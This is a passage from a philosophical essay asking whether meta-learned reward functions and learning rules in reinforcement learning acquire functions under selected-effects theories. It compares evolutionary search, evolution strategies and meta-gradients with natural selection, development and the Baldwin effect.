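Singh and colleagues ran exhaustive searches over reward functions that differed in success, and in each they kept the best one. Nobody copied the winner and altered it, so improvements could not build up. Garson's theory doesn't require copying, because differential retention is enough. It does require the candidates to affect one another's prospects through a common resource. Every agent ate alone in its own grid, and no reward function changed another's score. But each search had only one place to fill, so a candidate's chance of filling it depended on how the others scored. Garson's definition does not settle whether that place is a resource in the same sense as a pool that animals drink from.

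Evolutionary searches fit the idea of selection better. *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Co-Reyes and Miao, 2021) describes a population of about 300 loss functions, each written as a graph of simple mathematical operations. Each candidate first has to train an agent on an easy task, such as balancing a pole on a cart. If the agent fails, the candidate scores zero and is not tested further. The others go on to harder tasks, and the search mutates the more successful ones to produce new candidates. Good loss functions appeared after 20,000 to 50,000 mutations, which took about three days.

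When the search started from DQN, the same two improved versions kept emerging. One of them, DQNReg, adds a penalty on high value estimates, which counters ordinary DQN's tendency to overestimate how much reward an action will bring. The penalty is plausibly there because it held down overestimates in loss functions that then outcompeted others, which is the kind of explanation a selected-effects function requires. Because it kept emerging, it is unlikely to be an accident. A stronger test would be to run the search on tasks where overestimation does no harm and see whether the penalty still spreads.

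The search in *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* comes about as close to meeting Garson's population condition as software is likely to. It divides the update rules into groups called islands. Each new rule trains agents on five tasks, five times per task. If its score is at least the average for its island, it replaces one of the island's weakest members. The number of places is fixed and the standard for entry depends on the current members' scores, so one rule's success directly worsens the prospects of the others. Rules with higher scores are also more likely to become parents. A language model makes new rules by rewriting one component of a parent (65% of the time) or combining two parents.

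Some details of this search are less like natural selection. It chooses a second parent half for its score and half for how much its code differs from the first parent's, so a rule can pass on its parts partly because of that difference. The variation also isn't blind, because a language model proposes changes that have some prospect of working, whereas a biological mutation is no more likely to occur if it would help. The researchers banned standard mechanisms such as bootstrapping to see whether the model could come up with something new. The choice of model made a large difference. With the same selection procedure, the best rules reached 0.65 to 0.69 with GPT-5.2 and 0.37 to 0.47 with Claude 4.5 Opus, on a scale from 0 to 1.

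Selection therefore doesn't explain everything about these rules. But Garson's definition doesn't mention blind variation. It concerns why a variant lasted, and a variant proposed by a clever source can still last because of what it does. Parts that were there at the beginning are a more serious complication. If a search starts from DQN and ends with a rule that still contains most of DQN, much of that rule may be there because people wrote it into DQN. But Co-Reyes and Miao also ran a search from scratch, and its outer loop rediscovered temporal-difference learning, the prediction-error method on which Q-learning depends, rather than starting with it.

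### Evolution strategies and sampled rewards

Despite their name, *evolution strategies* are harder to classify. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, describe them as population-based. The method makes many randomly altered copies of η, tests them all, and uses the scores to estimate which way to move the original:

∇J ≈ E[(ε/σ) F(η + σε)]

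Here F is a copy's score, ε is a random number and σ sets the size of the alterations. In the earlier example with two actions, suppose η is 0 and the method tries +1 and −1. Agents end up choosing A with probability 0.73 under the first reward and 0.27 under the second. The estimate is (0.73 − 0.27)/2, or 0.23, close to the true slope of 0.25. The method then raises η in proportion to this estimate and discards both copies, including the better one.

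So the variants exist together and differ in success, but none survives. The method uses their scores only to move the point around which it scatters the next set of variants. One could still see a kind of inheritance here, in which every member of the next generation descends from a blend of all the previous members. If the method multiplies its estimate by σ² and divides by the average score, η moves to 0.46, exactly where the average would be if each of the two variants had left copies in proportion to its success. On a stricter reading, the method only uses the variants to measure a slope.

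Jackson, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, use a version closer to selection. They test both members of each opposite pair on the same task and count only which did better, because tasks differ in how many points they offer. They note that this amounts to selecting the winner of each pair.

In Pappalardo and colleagues' work, the reward network draws each intrinsic reward from a bell curve, and an outer reinforcement learner makes a reward more likely if it tended to come before high returns. Each adjustment uses the results of 30 lifetimes. The variants are the rewards the network might give in the same situation. Making one more likely leaves less probability for the others, so probability is something like a shared resource.

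Garson's example of a crying baby is a close parallel. If a piercing cry can get a function because it brings the baby's father, it seems that the network's habit of rewarding a certain movement can get one too. But the baby is learning, so an outer loop of this kind may satisfy Garson's definition and still resemble one long period of individual learning more than the history of a species.

### One rule and many agents

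DiscoRL's outer loop uses meta-gradients. On their project web page, *disco rl*, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) say that they create "a large population of agents", each in its own environment. All the agents use the same meta-network, so this population of learners is used to test a single learning rule rather than competing versions of it.

Suppose a bakery chain has 128 branches and one bread recipe. Each branch reports which small change would have improved its own bread, and head office adjusts the shared recipe by the average of these changes. Some loaves are better than others, but no recipe replaces another by selling more bread.

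The agents are not under selection either. In Gaspard's smaller version of the procedure, each of the 32 agents has a randomly assigned lifetime, and lifetimes of 100,000 steps are eight times as common as lifetimes of a million. An agent is removed when its lifetime ends, however well it has performed, and good and bad agents alike contribute to the average change in the rule. Gaspard did select the training games, however. The 16 used in the experiment came from the first 48 to pass a screening test, and half of them were chosen because they gave learning agents the largest advantage over simple habits.

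A little selection happens at the end of the process. DiscoRL's best Atari rule came from a particular stage of the run, so somebody must have compared versions from different stages and chosen one to release. But the averaged gradient had already produced all of those versions.

One might look for selection inside DiscoRL's rule. Garson allows neurons to form a population, and a meta-network has many parts that could do the same job. Suppose that η in the two-action example is the sum of two numbers, a and b, each of which adds to the agent's reward for choosing A. With both at 0, the first outer step raises each to 1. The slope that drives a's next step is then 0.105, but it would have been 0.197 without b. Each number's growth has therefore reduced the other's, because both depend on the same remaining room for improvement.

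This is a kind of competition, and it may be the best case for selection under meta-gradients. But a and b both remain, and neither has left more copies than the other, so there has been no differential retention. If the outer loop also shrank every number a little at each step, parts that contributed nothing could fade while useful parts stayed, and Garson's condition might then apply. The general method doesn't guarantee this, so a claim that it happens in a real meta-network would need evidence about the part in question.

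| Outer loop | Do variants exist together? | Do they differ in success? | Are some kept because of it? | Does the process copy them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | Yes, on a list | Yes | Yes, usually one | No |
| Evolution of rules | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with changes |
| Evolution strategies | Yes, for one round | Yes | No | Only as a blend |
| Outer reinforcement learner | Only as possible rewards | Yes | They become more likely | No, it repeats them |
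| Meta-gradient | No | There is only one | No | It gives one rule to every agent |

The last row also describes the learned rewards of Zheng and colleagues, because all their parallel agents learned from the same reward function.

A search with competing designs can keep several very different ones and combine them later. A meta-gradient improves a single rule in small steps, so it will not reach a design that requires making the rule worse first, except through luck or noise.

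### Selection in the two-action example

To see how much difference competition makes to the result, suppose there are three reward functions in equal numbers, with η at −1, 0 and 1, instead of the single one in the original example. A new agent learns from each for one step. The outer loop then copies each reward function in proportion to its agent's final probability of choosing A.

| η | Final probability of A | Share before copying | Share after copying |
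|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.49 |

The average η rises from 0 to 0.31 because the better reward functions become more common, while each individual function stays the same.

The *Price equation*, a standard tool of evolutionary theory, expresses this as a covariance, a measure of how far two quantities vary together. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes it in a form that becomes, for this example,

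Δη̄ = Cov(w, η) + E(wΔη)

where η̄ is the average η and w is *relative fitness*, each variant's success divided by the average success. The average probability of A is 0.5, so the three values of w are 0.54, 1 and 1.46. Multiplying each by its η and averaging gives (−0.54 + 0 + 1.46)/3, or 0.31. Since the average η was 0 to begin with, this is also the covariance. The second term covers any change in η between a parent and its copies. The copies here are perfect, so it is zero. If every copy came out 0.1 higher than its parent, the second term would add 0.1.

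Selection can also be written as a gradient. Grimmer gives an equation from the evolutionary biologist Russell Lande:

Δz̄ = G∇ln W̄

The change in the average trait, z̄, equals the heritable variation, G, times the slope of the logarithm of average fitness, W̄. If the three reward functions in the example were at −0.1, 0 and 0.1, their variance would be 0.0067. The slope of log success near η = 0 is 0.5, so the equation predicts a rise of 0.0033, which matches the result of copying in proportion to success. For the widely spaced values in the table, the same calculation gives 0.33 instead of 0.31, because the slope is not constant over that distance. Variation therefore plays the same role as the learning rate in gradient ascent, and the average trait doesn't change in a population with no variation.

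A meta-gradient can produce the same result without competing reward functions. The meta-gradient at η = 0 is 0.25, so an outer loop with a single reward function and a learning rate of 1.23 would also move η to 0.31.

The two methods soon give different results. Without mutation, the copying process reaches an average η of 0.54 after a second round and can never exceed 1, the best value available at the start. The meta-gradient in the original example raised η to 1.79 after two lifetimes. A real evolutionary search would need mutations to get that far.

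### Whether equal changes mean equal functions

If selection and gradient ascent can produce the same changes, they might also produce the same functions. The mathematical case that they can produce the same changes is strong. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) studies a simple way to train a neural network by mutation, which adds a small random number to every weight. The mutated network replaces the old one if it does at least as well. If it does worse, it still replaces the old one with probability e^(−βΔU), where ΔU is the increase in error and β sets how strict the test is.

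On average, this process follows the gradient without calculating it. Suppose a step to the left in a single weight reduces the error by 0.1, a step to the right increases it by 0.1, and β is 1. The process accepts every step to the left and about 90% of steps to the right, so the weight drifts left. If the slope were twice as steep, the process would accept about 82% of steps to the right, and the weight would drift nearly twice as fast. Gradient descent also moves a weight in proportion to the slope, and Whitelam and colleagues prove that, for very small mutations, the process is equivalent to gradient descent with random noise.

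They also tested the result in simulation. A network with 90 weights learned to reproduce a wave, and the average of 1,000 mutation runs closely followed the path of gradient descent. The average of 100 runs did the same for a deeper network with 7,489 weights. Individual runs varied around the average, and the correspondence eventually failed as mutations got larger. The proof also assumes that a network's error depends only on its weights. In an outer loop, a reward function's measured score depends partly on luck, so the proof would not apply without some averaging.

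More importantly, this form of evolution has no population. Whitelam and colleagues emphasize that one network is enough, and they say that more complicated schemes with groups of networks or changes in structure don't correspond to simple gradient descent. So their result does not show that meta-gradients have the kind of competition Garson requires. The form of evolution they study has little of that competition, since a mutant competes at most with the network it came from.

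The mutation process compares two actual networks and discards one. Gradient descent doesn't make even that small comparison. Each step replaces the old weights without first testing the new ones, even if the new ones turn out to be worse.

Frank makes a more general claim. He starts from the Price equation and arrives at a formula that covers natural selection, ordinary gradient descent, Bayesian updating and many other methods:

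Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

The force f is the slope of performance, the metric M rescales the step, b covers momentum and other biases, and ξ is noise. In a population, M is the covariance of the traits, and f comes from a regression of fitness on those traits. In the example, the variance of η (0.67) times the regression slope (0.46) is again 0.31. As the variants get closer together, the regression slope becomes an ordinary gradient, and the formula describes the movement of a single set of numbers.

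Frank describes the law as a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis, and the Price equation as a notational description of change. This makes the equation very general but limits its use for identifying functions. It holds even for rocks on a beach. If hard rocks outlast soft ones, hardness covaries with survival, and average hardness rises by exactly that covariance. Garson still denies that hardness has a function, so on his theory, fitting the equation is not enough to give a trait a function.

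Frank also shows that M, f, b and ξ are enough to calculate the change in the average, without further information about how common each variant was. That is why the formula applies to both populations and single learners. But Garson's condition is about whether there were variants and whether they affected one another, and the formula leaves out both facts.

In a literal application of the Price equation to DiscoRL, the covariance term, which represents selection, is zero because a single rule has no variance. All of the change falls in the second term, as though one parent had left one slightly different offspring. Frank derives the gradient by letting the variation shrink toward zero and rescaling the step, which is sound mathematics but doesn't mean that competing rules ever existed.

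In a more ambitious answer, Grimmer proves that many familiar forms of gradient descent, with random noise added, faithfully simulate the evolution of an asexual population divided into lineages. The noise must be of a specific size, tied to the mutation rate and to changes in the population's variation. He regards Frank's law as a way of classifying algorithms, since it does not specify which evolutionary process would produce a given algorithm. He also objects that the acceptance rule used by Whitelam and colleagues comes from physics and is of little use to an evolutionary biologist.

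This would not make DiscoRL's outer loop, as it stands, a simulation of evolution. Nobody added the required noise, and Gaspard's version of the procedure uses the Adam optimizer. Grimmer says Adam's momentum term needs altering before his result applies. Even with both changes, the computer might store only the center of a lineage and a measure of its spread. The mathematics would imply individuals that did better or worse, but those individuals would not be present. This is an efficient shortcut for predicting evolution, but for someone who thinks that functions come from actual successes and failures, it leaves out the events that create them.

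Selected-effects theories explain a trait by what earlier instances of it did. In the version with copying, η = 1 became more common because an agent had already learned from it and done well. In the original meta-gradient example, no agent had learned from a reward that favored A while η was 0. The first step made η positive because a calculation showed that this would help, so after that single step, a positive η had no earlier instances.

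This objection is weaker after the first step. By the third lifetime, agents have learned from rewards that favor A, and the outer loop has used their results to push η further in the same direction. If favoring A had stopped helping, the next steps would have reduced η. So past effects help explain why the reward still favors A, though not how it first came to do so. Garson's own definition concerns what a process recently favored, and a defender of meta-gradients could reasonably rely on that if selection in a population isn't also required.

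### Butlin's case for training

Butlin acknowledges that natural selection works on populations while learning works on what he calls systems, and he says the analogy between them is imperfect. But he thinks they share the feature that matters. Traits spread or die out because of their effects, and training similarly keeps combinations of weights that have the right effects and modifies those that have the wrong ones.

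Butlin is writing about ordinary training, but his account applies naturally to an outer loop. The system is the reward function or meta-network, whose features depend on η. Its input is the agents' experience, and its output is the rewards or targets it gives them. Its environment is the agents and their worlds, and the feedback that determines how η changes is the agents' extrinsic return. All the elements Butlin requires are present, whether the outer loop evolves competing candidates or follows a gradient.

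One difficulty is that gradient methods rarely preserve anything exactly. In the original example, η changed after every lifetime, but the reward continued to favor A over B. Butlin's account has to apply to general features like this one, not to exact values. This seems acceptable, since biologists also say that a heart persists through generations in which its exact shape varies. But someone has to specify the feature before asking what it is for, and different descriptions of the same numbers could give different answers.

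Boorse's leaking hose also seems a weaker objection here. Nothing adjusts the leak according to how well it poisons repairers, whereas the outer loop uses the results of each version of η to set the direction and size of the next change. Over many steps, this can produce something complicated, such as a reward function that encourages agents to explore and later to return to the goal.

Garson can accept all of this and still object that meta-gradient training lacks something essential to creating functions, a population whose members compete. He introduced the population condition to avoid assigning functions to rocks on a beach, and gradient methods are so different from that case that they may not need the condition. If the condition is only meant to exclude cases like the rocks, Butlin's reference to feedback and learning excludes them without also excluding meta-gradients. If competition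 is part of what creates a function, Garson is right to exclude meta-gradients, but he would need to explain why having a function should depend so heavily on having beaten a rival. The first option seems more plausible for rules like DiscoRL's, although it means accepting Shea's list of function-creating processes in place of Garson's single principle.

### How the outer loop affects what it finds

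Researchers have found that the choice of outer loop changes the results, sometimes a great deal. Jackson and colleagues gave the LPG rule two more inputs, the total length of an agent's lifetime and the fraction of it that had passed, so the rule could encourage exploration early and caution near the end. They then trained this kind of rule with evolution strategies and, separately, with meta-gradients.

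When trained with evolution strategies, the rule learned to use the information. Agents with longer lifetimes varied their choices for longer, and they often did worse than agents with short lifetimes at first but later overtook them. In one grid world with rare rewards, the new rule reached its best performance in an eighth of the steps that LPG needed without the extra inputs. The rule trained with meta-gradients earned less at every lifetime length and showed no consistent sign of adapting to the length.

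Jackson and colleagues obtained a similar shift with a different rule, from *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022), which used evolution strategies to train a small network that controls how far an agent's policy may move in one update. When they also gave the network the fraction of the agent's lifetime that had passed, it began by making nearly every action the agent tried more likely and ended by making them less likely. Although the network was trained on one simple arcade game, it also improved the learning of simulated walking robots.

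Jackson and colleagues attribute this result to the length of time each method considers, not to an ability of selection to find things that gradients can't. Because memory is limited, a meta-gradient covers only a few of the agent's learning steps at a time, so the outer loop favored rules that helped soon. Evolution strategies need only a final score, so they can judge an agent by its performance at the end of its whole lifetime. In this respect they are more like natural selection, which also works on the results of whole lives, but they do not keep any of the variants they test.

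Zheng and colleagues had already shown that meta-gradients can learn timing, since their learned reward anticipated a change in the objects' values. Their outer loop also used an estimate of the reward remaining in the lifetime, so the later experiment probably failed because it scored results over too short a period, not because of a limit of gradients in general.

Goldie and colleagues compared evolution strategies with language models that propose rules in code, using each to replace several parts of a standard learning algorithm. No method was best in every case. For the network from *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, the language model's proposals did worse than the evolved network on the training tasks but best on unfamiliar ones. Its proposals stayed close to its starting point, PPO, a human-designed algorithm that already works on many tasks. For an optimizer with a long list of inputs,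 evolution strategies produced a good rule, while the language model failed to use the extra information. In a later version that started from Adam, the language model's best rule again stayed very close to its starting point, and it beat the evolved optimizer on unfamiliar tasks.

The comparison was somewhat uneven because the language model's rules had settings tuned separately for each test environment. Goldie and colleagues also trained each learned rule only once, so chance may have affected the rankings. They used meta-gradients only for LPG, so the study doesn't compare gradients with evolution on the same rule. It does show that a finished rule's character can depend as much on where the search began as on what the search rewarded. Assigning a function to part of a rule would therefore require knowing both.

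### The outer loop under each version of the requirement

No outer loop satisfies the lineage version, and better training would not change that. Programs can pass on η to thousands of new agents, and an evolved rule may descend from many generations of earlier rules, but neither process is biological reproduction, and the rule's ancestry doesn't include an animal that felt fear.

Some methods satisfy the selection version of the requirement and others do not. Evolving populations of rules satisfy it if the relevant mechanism survived because it did what the emotion does. Exhaustive search and outer reinforcement learning satisfy it on a generous reading of Garson's common resource, and evolution strategies are a borderline case. Meta-gradients, as researchers normally use them, do not satisfy it. Some of the most impressive learned rules, including DiscoRL's, therefore do not meet the requirement.

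Engineers could easily fix this by training ten meta-networks side by side, regularly deleting the worst, and replacing it with a slightly altered copy of the best. This would take about ten times as much computing power, and the resulting rule might be no different from the one a single run would have produced. A defender of the selection version would have to say that training the other nine networks could make one agent afraid and another not, even if the two agents were identical in every present respect. This is the Swampman problem again, in a form that a well-funded laboratory could build.

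All of these outer loops can meet the feedback version, because in each of them results determine what stays. But a particular system meets it only if it kept a mechanism because of the right effect. Researchers could test this the way Zheng and colleagues did when they stopped counting the later benefits of exploration. DiscoRL suits this test well, because Oh and colleagues made every part of their agents, environments and meta-learning deterministic and able to restart from saved points.

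The two-stage version requires an inheritance, and LPG, DiscoRL and the many-lifetime rewards of Zheng and colleagues all supply one to new agents. Whether that inheritance already has a function depends on the previous two answers. It does in all three cases if feedback is enough, but in none of them if selection among rivals is necessary. On Millikan's view, the agent's own learning would then have no function to pass on.

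## Whether the inner loop counts as an individual's development

Under the two-stage version of the history requirement, an individual must also tune what it inherited through its own learning. Agents trained under a learned reward or update rule do learn, but it is less clear that their learning is related to the outer loop as an animal's development is related to its evolution.

### What a new agent inherits

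In the many-lifetime methods, the next agent inherits η, but a reset erases θ. Animals have a similar division. A blacksmith's children don't inherit the arm muscles that years of hammering built, because hammering doesn't change the genes in eggs or sperm. Keesing and Stork (1991) note in *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks* that animals also cannot write what they learn directly into their genes, though it can get there indirectly, through selection.

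Hinton and Nowlan (1987) argue in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* that writing a learned skill directly into the genes would be difficult even if biology allowed it. Some process would have to work backwards through learning and development to find the genetic changes that would produce the skill. That is very hard to calculate when each gene affects many connections and chance plays a part.

A meta-gradient uses information about how the agent learned, though it doesn't copy θ into η either. In the two-action example, an evolutionary search would use only the fact that agents with η at 1 end up choosing A 73% of the time. The meta-gradient also uses the fact that a small increase in η raises the agent's θ by the same amount. The details of an individual's learning can therefore affect the inheritance through a route that animals lack.

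The timing differs too. Zheng and colleagues also update η during lifetimes, so an agent's own experience can slightly change the reward it gets later in life.

Development also involves growth, which has little counterpart in the inner loop. Keesing and Stork describe how genes lay out the coarse structure of a nervous system and experience refines it. The inner loop only refines, because people choose the layout of the agent's network and it stays the same for life. Some learned rewards do have something like maturation. Wang notes that innate abilities need not be present at birth and can appear in a predictable order during childhood. Similarly, the learned reward that prepared agents for a change in the objects' values did so at a particular age. The lack of growth doesn't count against the inner loop, though, because the two-stage version requires only learning.

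### The Baldwin effect

If some individuals learn a useful skill more easily because of their genes, those genes will spread. After many generations, the skill may need little learning or none. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect, after James Mark Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896.

Hinton and Nowlan simulated an extreme case. Each organism has a network with 20 possible connections, and only one arrangement of them is useful. Each of its 20 genes makes one connection present, makes it absent, or leaves it as a switch for the organism to set by learning. The organism learns only by trying random settings for its switches, and it stops when it finds the useful arrangement.

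Without switches there are 2²⁰ possible organisms, or about a million, and all but one are equally useless. Selection can't favor partly correct organisms, because one with 19 correct connections does no better than one with none. Now suppose that a quarter of the genes are right, a quarter are wrong and half are switches, as at the start of the simulation. About 1 organism in 300 (0.75²⁰) has no wrong genes and could learn the arrangement. Among these, organisms with more correct genes have an advantage. If each gets 100 guesses, an organism with ten correct genes and ten switches has a 9% chance of finding the arrangement, and one with 15 correct genes and five switches has a 96% chance.

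In the simulation, evolution with learning found the arrangement after far fewer than a million organisms, and evolution without learning never found it. Part of the problem was that mating tends to break up a rare combination of 20 genes. A good organism had on average less than one good child without learning and more than one with it. However, selection did little to replace the last few switches with correct genes, because organisms could set them in a few guesses. Houghton (2024) stresses that in such cases organisms discover the trait by learning, but ordinary selection puts it into the genes.

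Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, argue that the simulation's result was about the ability to learn and did not show a learned behavior becoming innate. According to Fernando, Sygnowski and colleagues (2018), in *Meta-Learning by the Baldwin Effect*, Fontanari and Santos also confirmed that learning speeds up the search under the original conditions. Under some other starting conditions, learning makes no difference. Hinton and Nowlan themselves say that the effect is of little interest wherever evolution could find a good path without it.

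Fernando and colleagues tested the effect on neural networks that control a simulated running cheetah. They evolved populations of 500 networks. Each network's genes set its starting parameters and features of its learning, such as the learning rate. Each network went through ten episodes of 30 simulated seconds. In the *Baldwinian* runs, the network returned to its inherited parameters before each episode, and its offspring inherited those parameters, not the learned ones. In the *Lamarckian* runs, the network kept what it learned and passed it on. In the *Darwinian* runs, the network didn't learn.

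When the cheetah had to run forward in one episode and backward in the next, the Baldwinian runs did best. The Lamarckian runs did worst, because their cheetahs got stuck running backward. When the cheetah had to match a target speed that rose slightly with each episode, the Lamarckian runs did best, since what a cheetah had just learned was a good start for the next episode. The first comparison had only five runs, but the cheetahs' behavior makes the reason for the difference fairly clear.

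In the task with changing directions, learning rates also evolved differently, rising to between 0.005 and 0.01 in the Baldwinian runs and falling to 0.00001 in the Lamarckian ones. So an outer loop favors good learners when every agent has to start again, but it may favor agents that hardly learn when they keep what earlier agents learned.

A learned reward or update rule affects an agent only through learning, so the outer loop can't make learning unnecessary. A learned reward can give an agent something like an innate dislike by penalizing it the first time it approaches a harmful object, but the agent still has to learn to keep away. By contrast, the children Tooby and Cosmides describe are already careful in the dark before anything has attacked them. Fernando and colleagues' cheetahs are closer to these children because they inherit starting parameters, which give them some innate behavior.

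Hinton and Nowlan add in a footnote that an organism must be able to recognize the useful arrangement before learning can find it. Some traits that are now innate may therefore once have been goals that ancestors learned to reach. A learned reward supplies this kind of recognition, so it passes on something closer to a goal than to a finished habit.

### Four training histories

Neither Fernando and colleagues nor the other researchers whose methods are discussed here draw conclusions about emotion. The verdicts below come from applying the two-stage version to their methods, on the assumption that feedback is enough to give a reward or update rule a function.

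| Case | What happens | Is the two-stage version met? |
|---|---|---|
| Online tuning | A single agent's objective changes while it learns | No |
| Repeated resets | New agents keep starting under one changing rule | Yes, except by the earliest agents |
| Frozen rule | A finished rule trains a new agent | Yes |
| Frozen copy | Someone copies a trained agent and never changes its parameters again | Only if the copy continues the original's life or can learn in some other way |

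*A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls these methods online because they involve only one lifetime. Most of them adjust the meta-parameters after every learning step. In the 2018 method for learning a reward, Zheng and colleagues gave both η and θ random starting values inside the same agent. When Xu and colleagues replaced the formula for the return with a network, they trained it separately on each of 57 Atari games, with no transfer between games.

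They see this as an advantage, partly because the objective can change with the agent's circumstances. In one test, the agent had to predict the rewards of a random walk along a short chain. The reward at one end switched between 0 and −1 every 960 steps. The learned objective produced more accurate predictions than a standard method did with any fixed value of λ. This is learning to learn, but it all happens within one life. The agent starts with formulas that people wrote, so if designers can give things functions, a defender could say that it has an inheritance. An engineer could also pass the finished objective on to a new agent, which would then have an inheritance, but this would not change the first agent's history.

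Meta-training repeatedly resets the agent but keeps η, the parameters of the reward or update rule. The first agents get a random η, which has no function yet. Later agents inherit one that feedback has shaped, though no sharp line separates the two groups. The reward or rule therefore has a long history, while each agent has only a short one of its own. What an agent learns can still have a two-stage history, because it depends on both the inherited reward or rule and the agent's own experience. Similarly, a person's fear of a particular dog depends on what evolution built and on having been bitten.

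The inner loop most clearly counts as an individual's development when the learned rule is frozen. The rule in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* developed in toy environments and then trained agents on Atari games. Each Atari agent inherited a finished rule and did its own learning, which didn't change the rule. The two-stage version doesn't require an individual to contribute to later generations, since an animal that never breeds can still be afraid. It also doesn't matter much that Atari games were new to the rule, since a zebra born in a zoo has stripes with the same function as any other zebra's, even if the zoo has no biting flies.

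Suppose an agent learns under an inherited rule, and an engineer then makes a thousand copies of it and turns learning off. If a copy is a new individual, it inherited all of its tuning, so it fails a strict reading of the history requirement. If it is the original agent continuing on another computer, it has the original's history. People normally think of a program moved to a new machine as the same program, but it is hard to call a thousand copies running at once the same individual.

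The reason for requiring a history may matter more here than whether a copy is the same individual as the original. If the requirement is meant to explain why a state exists and what it is for, the original's learning explains the state in both the original and the copy. The copy therefore differs from Swampman, who resembles a living man only by coincidence. The copy qualifies on the feedback version, because learning strengthened the mechanism and copying preserved it. Anyone who requires the individual's *own* learning has to exclude the copy, and would then have to say that the original is afraid but its thousand identical copies are not.

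A copy with fixed parameters may also keep learning through changes in its internal activity. *Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners* describes recurrent networks that choose among four options whose payoffs keep changing. The researchers fixed the parameters after training, and the networks still used their internal activity to adjust their choices to new versions of the task. A copy that learns this way could meet the two-stage version in its own right, because it would inherit the parameters the original learned and then do its own learning through its activity.

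### Slow and fast learning in a mouse

This change of roles supports a serious objection to comparing the outer loop with evolution. Learning can happen on two timescales without the slower one being a phylogeny, as it did in the monkeys that learned how to learn. Wang describes three nested levels of learning in nature: evolution captures what hardly ever changes, an individual learns over years how whole types of task work, and the individual then adapts quickly to a particular task. The outer loop might correspond to the middle level instead of to evolution.

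Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, found the two faster levels in a single part of the mouse brain. Their mice could lick either of two spouts for water. On each trial, one spout might have a 60% chance of being loaded with water and the other a 10% chance, and water stayed in a loaded spout until the mouse licked it. The better side changed every 60 to 80 trials without any signal. Mice had to follow recent rewards within a session, and they got better at this over many sessions.

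The researchers also trained recurrent networks on this task. They fixed each network's connections during each 500-trial session and updated them only afterward, so within a session the network had to keep track of rewards through its activity alone. To find out whether mice do something similar, the researchers gave some mice a light-activated protein that blocks an enzyme neurons use to strengthen their connections. They shone light on the orbitofrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain, for three seconds after every choice in 30 sessions.

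The five treated mice took longer than five control mice to learn to use recent rewards. The same treatment had no detectable effect on another five mice that had already mastered the task. But when the researchers silenced the region's activity in trained mice on about 13% of trials, past rewards largely stopped influencing the choice that followed.

Slow learning therefore seems to change the connections in this region, and fast learning seems to depend on the region's activity. The groups were small, and the treatment delayed the slow learning without preventing it. Hattori and colleagues also can't rule out that other kinds of change in the connections contribute to fast learning. Still, this is good evidence that a slow process can build a faster one within a single life, since the slow learning happened during a mouse's weeks of training and not during its species' evolution.

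The frozen copy differs from an ordinary agent in that it is a copy and no longer learns. When the treatment blocked further strengthening of the connections in the trained mice, they kept the skill they already had, and there is no reason to think that the skill lost its function. Turning off an agent's learning should likewise not remove the function of what it has already learned, so any doubt about the frozen copy has to come from the copying.

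### What a defender of the two-stage version can say

A defender can accept all this and reply that the two-stage version doesn't need an evolutionary history. On accounts like Dretske's, an individual needs to start with something that already has a function. If we extend this idea to machines, an outer loop could provide that starting point instead of evolution.

The defender then needs a way to distinguish what an individual inherits from what it acquired earlier in its own life. Otherwise, what a mouse learned in its first two weeks of training could count as its inheritance in the third. A natural answer is that an individual inherits something only if it did not go through the process that produced it. Agents that start after a reset pass this test, but an agent tuned online does not.

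An objector might say that a reset doesn't create a new individual. A patient who lost every memory each night but kept the same tastes would have to relearn everything each morning, yet would still be one person, not a series of descendants. Zheng and colleagues describe their own method in a way that could support this objection. They say that the reward network and the agent can be seen together as one large recurrent network, in which the agent's learning is part of the network's activity. On this description, a reset happens inside a single long-lived system.

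But the 64 agents that learn in parallel in that method have no access to what the others have learned, so they are more like siblings than like one patient on successive mornings. One can still describe them as parts of a single system, but one can also describe a species as a single long-lived thing whose bodies are constantly replaced. If animals can have an inheritance under that description, agents can too.

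So the reply works for agents that start with a reward or rule developed in earlier lifetimes. However, it makes nested training less important than it first seemed. If an individual only needs to start with something that has a function, a process resembling evolution need not have produced it. A learning rule that a person wrote by hand would do just as well, provided that people can give such rules functions. So someone who thinks that only evolution or something very like it can supply the first stage will reject the reply.

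### Whether each function needs its own history

Even if an agent has the right two-part history, we can't assume that training optimized each of its abilities separately. In *How etiology does, and how it should, shape modeling choices in neuroscience*, Elber-Dorozko criticizes a similar assumption about brains. Neuroscientists often train a network on a task, find that its activity correlates with brain activity, and explain the match by saying that evolution or learning optimized the brain for that task too. Elber-Dorozko objects that many abilities did not come from an optimizing process of their own.

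Some abilities are side effects. People can play chess, but evolution did not adapt the brain for it, so a program built only for chess is unlikely to play the way people do. Similarly, a scientist unfamiliar with light bulbs might notice that a bulb gives off heat and build a radiator to explain how. The radiator would heat the room well but would be a poor guide to the bulb, whose parts are there to give off light. Other abilities are fragments of broader ones. Telling zebras from tigers helped our ancestors survive, but no separate process produced that ability. A network trained only to tell the two apart might call anything black and white a zebra, which would not work for an animal that also has to recognize black and white cats.

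The mouse study contains a possible example. Because water stayed in a loaded spout, a side was more likely to give water if it had not been tried for a while. The trained networks learned to alternate between the sides, but the mice did not. Hattori and colleagues had optimized the networks for this task alone, whereas the mouse brain evolved to do much else. Elber-Dorozko makes the same general point about two-option tasks, in which people presumably use a system for making all kinds of decisions.

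The warning also applies to learned rewards. In the room with three objects, the reward function of Zheng and colleagues penalized agents for approaching object B, which was never worth having. The outer loop was improving the total reward over a lifetime, so the penalty might be just one output of a general method for estimating what each object is worth, rather than the product of a separate mechanism for avoiding harm. A network trained only to avoid B might work quite differently.

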